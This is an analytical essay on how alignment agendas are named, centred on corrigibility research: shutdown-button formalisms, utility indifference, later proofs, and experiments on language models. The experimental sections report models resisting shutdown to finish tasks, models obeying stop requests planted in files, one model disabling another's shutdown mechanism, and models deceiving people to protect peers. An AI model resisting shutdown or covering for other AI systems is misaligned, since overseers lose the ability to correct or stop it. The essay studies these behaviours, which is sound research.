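# How naming an alignment research agenda by its aim or by its method shapes what gets studied

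## Names for aims and names for methods

AI alignment is the technical study of how to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who build them. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as working out how to design, train, inspect and test highly capable systems so that they produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want".

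The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained why this is hard in an essay for Edge. AI researchers usually take as given a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and build a machine that picks the actions with the highest expected number. The machine can do this very well and still make terrible choices, because the function leaves out most of what people care about. As Russell put it, "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". In a well-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

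Russell's essay then names an aim and proposes a method, and the two are easy to confuse. The aim is "value alignment", meaning a good match between the machine's utility function and human values. The method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what that person must be trying to achieve. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is worth something to the owner. One could pursue value alignment in many other ways, and use inverse reinforcement learning for other ends, such as working out what a burglar is after.

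Alignment researchers group their work into research agendas, bodies of work by several people over several years that they and others treat as one programme. Some agendas are named after a result, property or problem, with no technique specified (aim-named agendas), and others after a technique, with no purpose specified (method-named agendas). Researchers disagree about whether this difference affects what people in an agenda go on to study.

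### Six agendas and the machinery they share

Most current alignment research deals with language models. A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first adjust the parameters until the model predicts a huge quantity of existing text well. The resulting model imitates text and is often a poor assistant, so developers then train it by reward. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If r(x, y) is the score for answering a prompt x with a text y, the algorithm searches for parameters that maximize the average of r(x, y). This is Russell's set-up with r as the utility function, and it has the same weakness, because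 training pushes the model towards high scores whether or not they reflect what anyone wanted.

The scores often come from human raters who read two answers and mark the better one. Raters can't read millions of answers, so developers commonly train a second network to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the scores. Raters can only reward what they can judge, so a rater who can't follow a long proof may well prefer a wrong proof that looks tidy.

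As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can record activations and alter them during the computation. The numbers come without labels, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they represent.

Three of the six agendas have aim names:

- Corrigibility research looks for AI systems that let their operators correct them or shut them down without resistance.
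- Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about a situation, even where human raters could not tell a true report from a false one.
- Scalable oversight research looks for ways in which people can go on supervising AI systems once the work is too difficult, or there is too much of it, for them to check directly.

The other three have method names:

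- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is training by reward with scores that come from human raters.
- Debate has two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.
- Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations while it runs.

The aim names refer to different kinds of things. Corrigibility is a property, so one can imagine testing a finished machine for it. Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem, which researchers either solve or fail to solve. Scalable oversight is a condition on supervision, and it concerns the people and procedures around a machine as much as the machine itself. A procedure that meets this condition now may fail it next year, when the models are better but the supervisors are the same. Researchers therefore probably judge success differently in the three cases.

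An aim can also be a method for reaching a broader aim. Debate is one method for scalable oversight, which is itself one route to alignment. Someone who runs experiments on debate could accurately call the work debate, scalable oversight or alignment research. An agenda's name therefore reflects a choice about how broadly to describe the work, and people can make that choice for many reasons.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

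Before 2014, the established term at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, was "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's 2001 definition covered any way of getting AI systems to act helpfully and harmlessly. But the word "friendly" suggested the narrower task of giving a machine kind feelings, when MIRI meant the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and steerable. It also sounded whimsical for a serious research programme.

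The alternatives also had problems. "Safe AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) invited the objection that no one could promise safety. "Ethical AGI" sounded like moral philosophy. "The control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, suggested a fight with a machine that was already hostile. MIRI wanted a term with fewer connotations.

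MIRI changed "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in drafts of its new research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled there that Russell had suggested the term. MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" because it did not want readers to think that learning human values was the whole problem.

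Who coined the term is less clear. Another participant in the thread asked Russell at a public event, and he denied having named the problem. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, by the researcher davidad, traces "alignment" to an essay Russell published in November 2014, the same month Edge published his *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). But davidad also found "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter. The term still needed explaining in April 2015, when Quanta Magazine published *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), in which the interviewer asks Russell what "provably aligned" means. According to davidad, the word became popular in 2018, when Rohin Shah's newsletter and then the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, used it in their titles. By then Russell had begun to prefer other names.

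In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's December 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They split the task into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They argued that a working system that seemed to meet these challenges would not be enough without a theoretical understanding of why to trust it.

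Less than two years later, a second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), asked how to make the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". Both agendas used the word "aligned", but they defined it differently. A system that faithfully serves a malicious operator fails the 2014 definition but passes the 2016 one, if the later one is read literally.

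That is a small case of goalpost drift, in which an agenda keeps its name while its success criterion (the test that decides whether a piece of work counts as progress or as a solution) changes. Method names can undergo technique drift, in which the name stays the same but the technique changes, much as people still "dial" numbers on telephones that have no dial. Both kinds of drift make it hard to compare claims from different years, because the same word in two papers may refer to different achievements. Drift is not a fault in itself, since it would be odd if criteria never changed as researchers learned more.

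The neutral word "alignment" was also easy to define in different ways. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, used it for the narrower task of building an AI that tries to do what its operators want. People at MIRI kept using it for all the technical work that helps powerful AI turn out well, including work on limiting what a system can do. So two researchers can agree on every technical point about a project for keeping a hostile AI too weak to cause harm and still disagree about whether it is alignment research. Christiano objected to the broader definition because almost everyone in AI thinks their work helps things turn out well, so almost everyone could call their work alignment.

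MIRI faced a more practical difficulty in 2016, when it had two agendas with the same aim and a title stating that aim could not tell them apart. That July, it added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) saying that the older agenda would appear under a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to help distinguish it from the other one. The new title still states the aim, but "Agent Foundations" identifies the agenda by its subject matter, the theory of idealised agents. Naming a programme by its aim separates it from programmes with other aims, but does much less to separate it from those that pursue the same aim in a different way.

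### Maslow on problems and means

The worry that methods can dictate what scientists study predates AI. *Problem-Centering vs. Means-Centering in Science* (1946), by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, distinguishes problem-centred scientists, who start from a question and use whatever tools might answer it, from means-centred scientists, who start from an instrument, technique or procedure. Maslow listed nine mistakes that too exclusive a concern with method encourages. The most relevant here is "Fitting problems to techniques rather than vice-versa". Researchers who have mastered one measurement look for things to measure with it, and stop seeing the questions it can't address as scientific.

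Several of the other mistakes follow from that one. Researchers prize polish over significance and overvalue numbers. An orthodoxy forms that blocks new methods, excludes many problems from the science and makes scientists "safe" when they ought to be daring. And because means-centred scientists neglect questions of value, they lose the criteria for judging whether an experiment, even a flawless one, was worth doing.

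Maslow was writing about what scientists attend to, which can differ from what their work is called. A researcher may care only about one favourite technique while working under the heading "scalable oversight", or may work on RLHF solely out of concern for the problem. Applying Maslow's argument to names therefore requires the further premise that a method name tends to draw attention to the method, or at least to attract people who already focus on it. Maslow offers a little support for this in a footnote. He conceded that some writers define "method" very broadly to avoid these dangers, but he thought even that was a mistake, since less wise readers would draw the wrong conclusions however carefully they were warned. On this view, a careful definition in the first paper does not protect an agenda from what its name suggests to later readers.

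### McDermott on wishful names

Thirty years later the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked names from the opposite side. The paper is a short, funny polemic against sloppy habits in AI, which McDermott admitted to sharing. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which meant giving routines and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes at length, McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone can be persuaded that it carries out some part of understanding.

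Suppose a program reads short English sentences. Its main routine finds the verb, works out who did what to whom, and stores the result as a small record. The program's rule for the verb "give" is that the receiver has the object afterward and the giver no longer does. When the programmer types "Ann gave Bob a book" and asks who has the book, the program prints "Bob".

If the routine is called UNDERSTAND and it answers correctly, it is natural to report that the program understands simple sentences about giving. If the same code is called G0034, the session record says only that G0034 filled three slots and applied a rule, and anyone who wants to call that understanding has to argue for it. The argument soon meets trouble, because given "Ann gave Bob a cold", the routine outputs that Ann has recovered. This error looks like a small gap in the program's understanding, which one more rule will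 close, when the routine is called UNDERSTAND, but when it is called G0034, the error is evidence about whether the routine does anything that should be called understanding.

McDermott's second example is closer to the names of agendas. Newell and Simon had called an early program the General Problem Solver, which in McDermott's view caused a lot of needless excitement. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes the suggested replacement, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Unlike G0034, which has no content, this name describes the technique, so McDermott was recommending that people name a program for its method.

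Mitchell extended the objection to benchmarks, which AI researchers name after the skills they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on benchmarks like these, newspapers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many of the tests let programs find the right answers through statistical patterns, without the skill in the test's name. Language models have improved enormously since Mitchell wrote, but the objection doesn't depend on how good they are, because a high score on a test called "understanding" shows only that a model does well at what the test measures.

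The analogy with research agendas is imperfect. UNDERSTAND names something that already exists and implies that it works, whereas "eliciting latent knowledge" names a goal and doesn't imply that anyone has achieved it. The risk arises when people apply the label to a product, as when somebody trains a model and reports that it is "corrigible", meaning only that it passed one test of switching off on request. An agenda's name makes this easy because the same words are used for the problem and for whatever people build while working on it.

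Read this way, Maslow's and McDermott's advice is compatible. Researchers can choose what to work on by looking at the problem and still name what they build after what it does. But an agenda usually has only one name, so its founders have to decide which piece of advice to give up.

### Four questions to ask of an agenda

One can check these arguments against an agenda's history by asking how its researchers judged success, who paid for the work, what made people think they were making progress, and whether the success criterion or the technique changed while the name stayed the same.

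Maslow's argument predicts that researchers on a method-named agenda will take their criterion for success from the technique. They will check whether a new version beats the old one on the usual measure, and few will ask whether the measure matters. Researchers on an aim-named agenda should take their criterion from the problem, even if nobody can yet meet it, much as Soares and Fallenstein asked for a theoretical understanding that no one had. McDermott's argument is less favorable to aim names. If the name already says what the thing does, people will be inclined not to test whether it does it, whereas with a method name they have to argue separately that the method achieves something.

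The two arguments conflict most over funding. Maslow complained that means-centred science rewards caution and puts technicians rather than discoverers in commanding positions. If that holds for money too, method-named work should find support more easily, since funders can see what they are paying for. The General Problem Solver suggests instead that a grand aim in the title attracts support because funders hope it will be achieved. Both could be true of different funders, since a company trying to improve a product and a charity worried about catastrophe have little reason to respond to the same names.

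Researchers' sense of progress should also differ between the two kinds of agenda. Maslow would expect a method-named agenda to produce many rising numbers, with some doubt about their overall significance, and an aim-named agenda to feel slow. McDermott would expect people in an aim-named agenda to feel they have made more progress than they have, because each repair to UNDERSTAND feels like more understanding. The danger is greatest when researchers use a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models, in place of a goal nobody can yet test, and then call the task by the goal's name. Jocelyn Paine's review *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2009) singles out another mistake McDermott's paper describes, in which a researcher finds the faults in version one of a program and behaves as if version two already existed. An agenda that advances mainly by discovering why proposals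 fail will have to guard against this mistake.

McDermott's argument implies that aim names will undergo goalpost drift, in which the name's meaning shrinks to fit whatever people have managed to build. This happened to the General Problem Solver, whose name by 1976 was, in McDermott's words, "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles". Maslow's argument suggests that a method-named agenda will keep its technique and change its problems, because an orthodoxy protects the method. Neither argument gives much reason to expect technique drift, in which an agenda changes its techniques but keeps its name. If method-named agendas do this freely, their names don't hold researchers to the method, and the extra premise that connects Maslow's argument to names looks weak.

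A rival view is that names follow the work and don't change it. On this view, researchers who want guarantees will name a problem, engineers who have something that works will name the technique, and any later difference between their agendas comes from the people and their tastes. Many researchers do treat their own labels as unimportant. Soares and Fallenstein filed one of their problems under "decision theory", but granted that it could equally count as game theory and said the label was secondary to the goal, a procedure that reliably finds the best available action. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has also called its labels unimportant. MIRI switched from "Friendly" to "aligned" in four weeks or less, between drafts of a single document, which is hardly long enough for the new word to have reorganised the research.

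MIRI's staff chose "alignment" over "value alignment" because they expected the longer name to mislead people about what the problem included. This is only weak evidence against the rival view, because it shows what they believed about names but not that they were right. Better evidence would come from an agenda that changed its name partway through, or from the same people working under both kinds of name. If names have no effect, the answers to the four questions should be the same under either name.

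The rival view looks weakest on funding. In the forum discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a commenter suggested that MIRI present its subject as keeping an AI's goals fixed while it modifies itself. The commenter reasoned that a trading firm with self-modifying software would pay for proof that the software still pursued profit, and that MIRI could carry on with much the same research. The commenter called this "just a branding suggestion", but it assumes that a new name can change who funds the research even if the research stays the same.

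## Corrigibility, named for a property wanted in AI systems

In May 2014, Robert Miles suggested the phrase "corrigible reasoning" in a thread on Eliezer Yudkowsky's Facebook page. People at MIRI had been discussing the idea without a settled name for it. Miles used "corrigible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". Yudkowsky later remembered inventing the word himself, but credited Miles when someone brought up the old comment.

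The first paper on corrigibility followed that autumn. MIRI's October announcement, *New paper* (2014), credits it to the institute's "Friendly AI research team" and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The team's name shows that the word "corrigibility" is slightly older than MIRI's switch to "alignment". The word named a property that nobody knew how to build into an AI system, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what would count as having built it.

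### What the 2015 paper asked for

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) begins by arguing that an agent that maximises a utility function will usually score higher on it by continuing to maximise it, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. This reason remains even if the agent knows that its programmers made a mistake, because it still ranks outcomes by its current goals, and the correction makes the outcome worse by those goals.

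They called an agent corrigible if it did at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds other agents or rewrites itself.

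Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, which is a stricter standard than not resisting. An agent penalized for deception would have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, which nobody would do.

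To get something they could prove theorems about, they shrank the problem to a button. The agent takes one action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

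1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, or successors to itself, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues said they were using the button as a small model of the larger problem and did not plan to attach one to a real agent. The model's five requirements omit general honesty and the repair of safety measures, which are both among the four traits.

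### Why utility indifference fails

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it will give up a few points to keep people from pressing the button, for instance by hiding a fault. If the programmers raise the shutdown reward to 50, the agent may instead misbehave on purpose so that someone presses it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both motives, but only until the agent's prospects change, as they would if it won a lottery.

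Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, makes the agent recompute the balance as it goes. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, the goal is an agent that wants to keep its switch in working order but doesn't want to cause or prevent its use. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

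f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here E stands for expected value. Suppose an action leads to 10 points of U_N if nobody presses and 2 points of U_S if somebody does. Then f is 8, and if p is the probability of a press, the agent expects (1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) points, which equals 10 for any value of p.

This design meets the first requirement. By the time anyone presses the button, the agent has taken its first action, so f is a constant and the agent picks whichever second action scores best on U_S, and shuts down. The design also meets the fifth requirement, though awkwardly, because before any press the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press.

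That certainty makes it fail the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery. Careful software, which halts the machines when someone presses the button, gives the figures above. Hasty software is worth 10.1 points of U_N, but it would leave the machines running after a press, which U_S scores at −1000. The correction f is now 10.1 + 1000, so the total is 10.1 whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore writes the hasty software to gain a tenth of a point. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how small the gain or how great the damage.

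The technique has "indifference" in its name and a correct theorem behind it, but the agent still has a reason to interfere with the button. Although p drops out of the sum, the agent can gain by choosing which outcomes lead to a press. Suppose it is about to watch a coin toss worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected U_N given no press is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, every outcome without a press is heads, and that expectation rises to 10. So the agent builds the arm and causes its own shutdown, violating the third requirement. If it found an arm that pressed the button on heads, it would remove the arm, violating the second.

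Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open". They also noted that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, because somebody has to decide how much U_N the agent should sacrifice to keep its machines stoppable. "At all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

This is close to what we would expect from Maslow's argument if an agenda is named for its aim. The researchers based their criterion for success on the problem and rejected the best available technique because it failed. They also admitted they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails", which left others free to decide what it should mean.

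### Christiano's broader sense

In a 2017 blog post also titled "Corrigibility", Paul Christiano deliberately used the word as broadly as possible. Christiano had in mind an AI that serves its user's short-term preferences. These normally include staying in control, staying informed and being able to shut the AI down, so an AI that served them well would be corrigible without any special mechanism. Christiano also expected such an AI to help its user make it more corrigible, so developers could start with one that was only roughly corrigible.

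A commenter later pointed out a case where an AI would be corrigible in Christiano's sense but not by the 2015 definition. Christiano's AI follows the preferences its user would have on reflection. If it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that those preferences favour keeping it running, it will resist the user's actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano agreed that people's considered preferences might favour an AI that isn't corrigible, and suggested that they might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for robustness.

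The goal that "corrigibility" named had drifted. A proof about buttons does little to show whether an AI keeps its user well informed, and an AI that does so might fail the first of the five requirements. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a later forum post, warns that alignment researchers use the word in many ways, then adopts another sense from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky.

### Holtman's proof and the argument about it

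Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to meet the five requirements. The running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't lobby them, people press the button after the sixth time step. It can delay this by building nine cars in a step instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for a later press.

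An ordinary maximiser lobbied whenever it had any power to do so. Holtman then added a correction term similar to f. With this term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric ones after the button press, and did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power compared.

Holtman's main change was to put the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or something else could alter it. An agent that can lose its goals has a reason to protect them, including the part that governs its behaviour after the shutdown button is pressed, and so to pass that part on to its successors. Holtman also added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs for shutdown to work, and met it with a 10,000-point penalty for letting the equipment fall below a minimum standard.

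Holtman concluded that the agent would meet all six requirements under stated conditions, but the support for them varies. The first and fifth have proofs, which assume that the agent can preserve its reward function and that the rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever function it has. For the second and third, Holtman relied on engineers to make tampering with the button take substantial resources. In a simulation where tampering raised car production by 1%, the agent pressed or disabled the button. Holtman expected advanced agents to prefer helpers they could stop when delegating part of a task, such as building engines. A revised version of the paper added that an agent could meet all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

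Yudkowsky, who hadn't read the paper, called the claims in its abstract "very large" and said it would be very surprising if the paper fulfilled them. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, read about six pages and objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible when it merely had a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner used the word for a way of thinking in which a system recognises that its own motives may be flawed beyond repair and so defers to people. Turner also asked how the agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Turner's own papers use "POWER" for the formal quantity and "power" for the everyday idea, a milder version of McDermott's advice to call the routine G0034.

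Holtman replied that Turner's description of the proof was broadly correct and that mathematical papers routinely use words in this way. Five of the six properties came from the paper that had introduced the term. Holtman thought the critics wanted a guarantee of perfect safety, which nobody could give. Holtman wanted the agent to stop no matter what hit the button, even a rock, because an unnecessary halt is better than trusting a machine to recognise human beings in an emergency. Holtman had already begun to avoid the word "corrigibility" in technical papers, except as a keyword when discussing related work, after finding in late 2019 that people's understanding of it was "all over the place".

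Holtman had the better case on what the published criterion was, since it isn't fair to fault a proof for addressing the list in the founding paper. Turner was right about the abstract, which describes a layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Most readers would take that as a claim about how real machines will behave. Neither critic raised what seems the strongest objection, that Holtman hadn't proved the whole list. The theorems cover obedience after the button is pressed and normal work before then, but meeting the requirements about leaving the button alone depends on how well somebody builds it. The paper made real progress on the 2015 problem, but it didn't prove that the agent would never manipulate its operators.

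### The shutdown problem gets its own name

The 2015 paper used shutdown as a small version of the corrigibility problem, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley made it the whole subject. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. It omits the earlier paper's requirement about building other agents. Thornley's theorems began as part of an entry in a prize contest, the AI Alignment Awards. Thornley wanted to interest academic decision theorists, and three short conditions suit them well.

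*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the central result. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether anyone has tampered with the button, and Thorstad points out that some natural solutions drop it.

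Thorstad also loosened the conditions, starting by replacing the button with a request. Thorstad then dropped the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent that is about to do something terrible perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. The agent has to comply only in specified circumstances. Thorstad is interested in arguments that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, so the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to such a catastrophe. An agent could meet these conditions and still refuse to stop halfway through a spreadsheet. They would therefore be a poor specification for a product, but they suit Thorstad's question, which is whether the difficulty of shutdown supports those arguments.

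Even the original criterion now exists in two versions. Thorstad gives the four traits as the 2015 formulation of the shutdown problem and labels them S1 to S4. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the five button requirements from the same 2015 paper and labels them S1 to S5, so "S2" means honesty in Thorstad's paper and leaving the button alone in Nayebi's.

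Nayebi's design scores an agent separately on five things: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted, and the gaps between the weights stop the agent from trading safety for success at its task. In the simplest case, the agent can act at once, wait for a human decision or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 on the deference score and the other two choices earn −1, so the agent always waits. Nayebi extended the guarantee, with a bound on the probability of failure, to agents that act over many steps, create other agents and have learned the scores imperfectly.

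The scores must be separate because of another of Nayebi's theorems, which covers a class of environments where the agent can shut down, rewrite its own reward, and earn reward in states that people regard as catastrophic. No single reward summed over time can meet all five requirements across that class. Nayebi also showed that an agent can meet the requirements that apply to a single decision and still do more harm than good on average.

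The toaster objection partly applies here. Under Nayebi's weights, task reward can't outweigh the truth score an agent loses by lying, but the agent could still look for misleading statements that score as true. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk depends on how well developers train and test the scores.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid goal updates sent by people through designated channels. Hudson's method lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, then removes its reason to refuse. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and a tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request. Suppose that going straight and refusing the request is worth 10 points, going straight and accepting it is worth 6, and taking a detour to disable the signal is worth 9. The method scores each route as if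 the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus, such as 0.1, for accepting. Going straight and accepting is now worth 10.1, and the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent also judges each action only by the score it gets at that moment, so it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

Hudson's method meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements, and an extension of it meets the fourth. It works for nearly any goal that doesn't include self-preservation for its own sake. Like Holtman's design, it requires people to build the system so that interfering with it leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

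Holtman wrote that the 2019 paper closed the major open points. Six years later Nayebi offered "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", and in 2026 Hudson wrote that the literature still lacked goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Each addressed a different problem, though someone who read only the abstracts might think the field had solved the same one three times. Holtman wanted a safety layer for any utility maximiser, Nayebi wanted guarantees that survive imperfect learning, and Hudson wanted corrigibility with no loss of performance.

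### What language models do when told to stop

None of these proofs applies directly to a language model, which has no utility function that anyone can inspect. Experimenters instead measure how often a model continues after they tell it to stop.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

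Clearer instructions helped a great deal. A line in the user's prompt telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that Grok 4 should allow it even with the task unfinished, the rate was 67%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% with the strongest wording, which told it that this should "take priority over literally any other instruction". The same wording appears in an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

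In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same set-up by reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. The model seemed to be trying to finish what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting shutdown when the team stated that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained that they could comply by continuing to run the command. They also stopped when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

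A researcher from Palisade Research, which introduced the set-up, replied that Palisade had also attributed the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks, and never to a survival instinct. But the two groups disagreed about whether the priority instruction always eliminated resistance.

Both results fit the 2015 argument, which assumes only that a system has a goal that shutdown would interrupt. They are weaker evidence about whether models meet the 2015 standard, because a model that stops when its instructions rank stopping above the task may have just as much incentive to continue under other instructions. They are weaker still as evidence about catastrophe. Thorstad notes that resistance in these trials harmed nobody and that the behaviour was hard to remove in only one of the thirteen models.

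*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) addresses the reliance on a single task by inserting stop requests into recordings of software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding assistants (SWE-chat). The 63,000 tests covered seven models, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points in each of 150 recordings. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on developers' sessions.

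They also let each model check a cryptographic signature to see whether a request came from its trusted operator. In a separate run without the check, non-compliance generally rose. They then hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during command-line tasks. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
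|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, including an attacker, while Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones. So a high rate of stopping can be a weakness, and a refusal may be reasonable caution. But doubt about whether a request was genuine doesn't explain some refusals, since 60.8% of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed the request. When a budget warning told Kimi to cease all activity, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

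By this test, Holtman's agent would have a defect, because it stops even when a falling rock presses the button. The 2015 paper assumed that the programmers would be the ones pressing it. Who may give the order matters much more for a model that constantly reads text from strangers, so this addition to the criterion seems justified.

OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports another set of experiments, in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance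 of finishing the assigned work, so ambiguity about the task explains this behaviour less easily. An agent could behave this way and still meet all five button requirements, which cover only its own button and the agents it builds.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the agenda went wrong by treating corrigibility as a limit on some other goal. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer has a reason to stay switched on, which designers then have to counteract. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes an agent whose only goal is to empower a designated person to guide, correct and control it. This design drops U_N, which removes the tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. The agent does useful work only because ignoring the designated person's instructions would reduce that person's control.

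Under the demanding test Harms proposes, an agent fails if its principal tells it to throw away all the food in a pantry and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is serving a goal other than the principal's control. It also fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Harms accepts that this approach would produce an amoral machine and calls the plan extremely dangerous, though less so than building a superintelligence with values of its own. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed the theory and that nobody was working on corrigibility full time. According to the interview's introduction, no AI company was pursuing the strategy.

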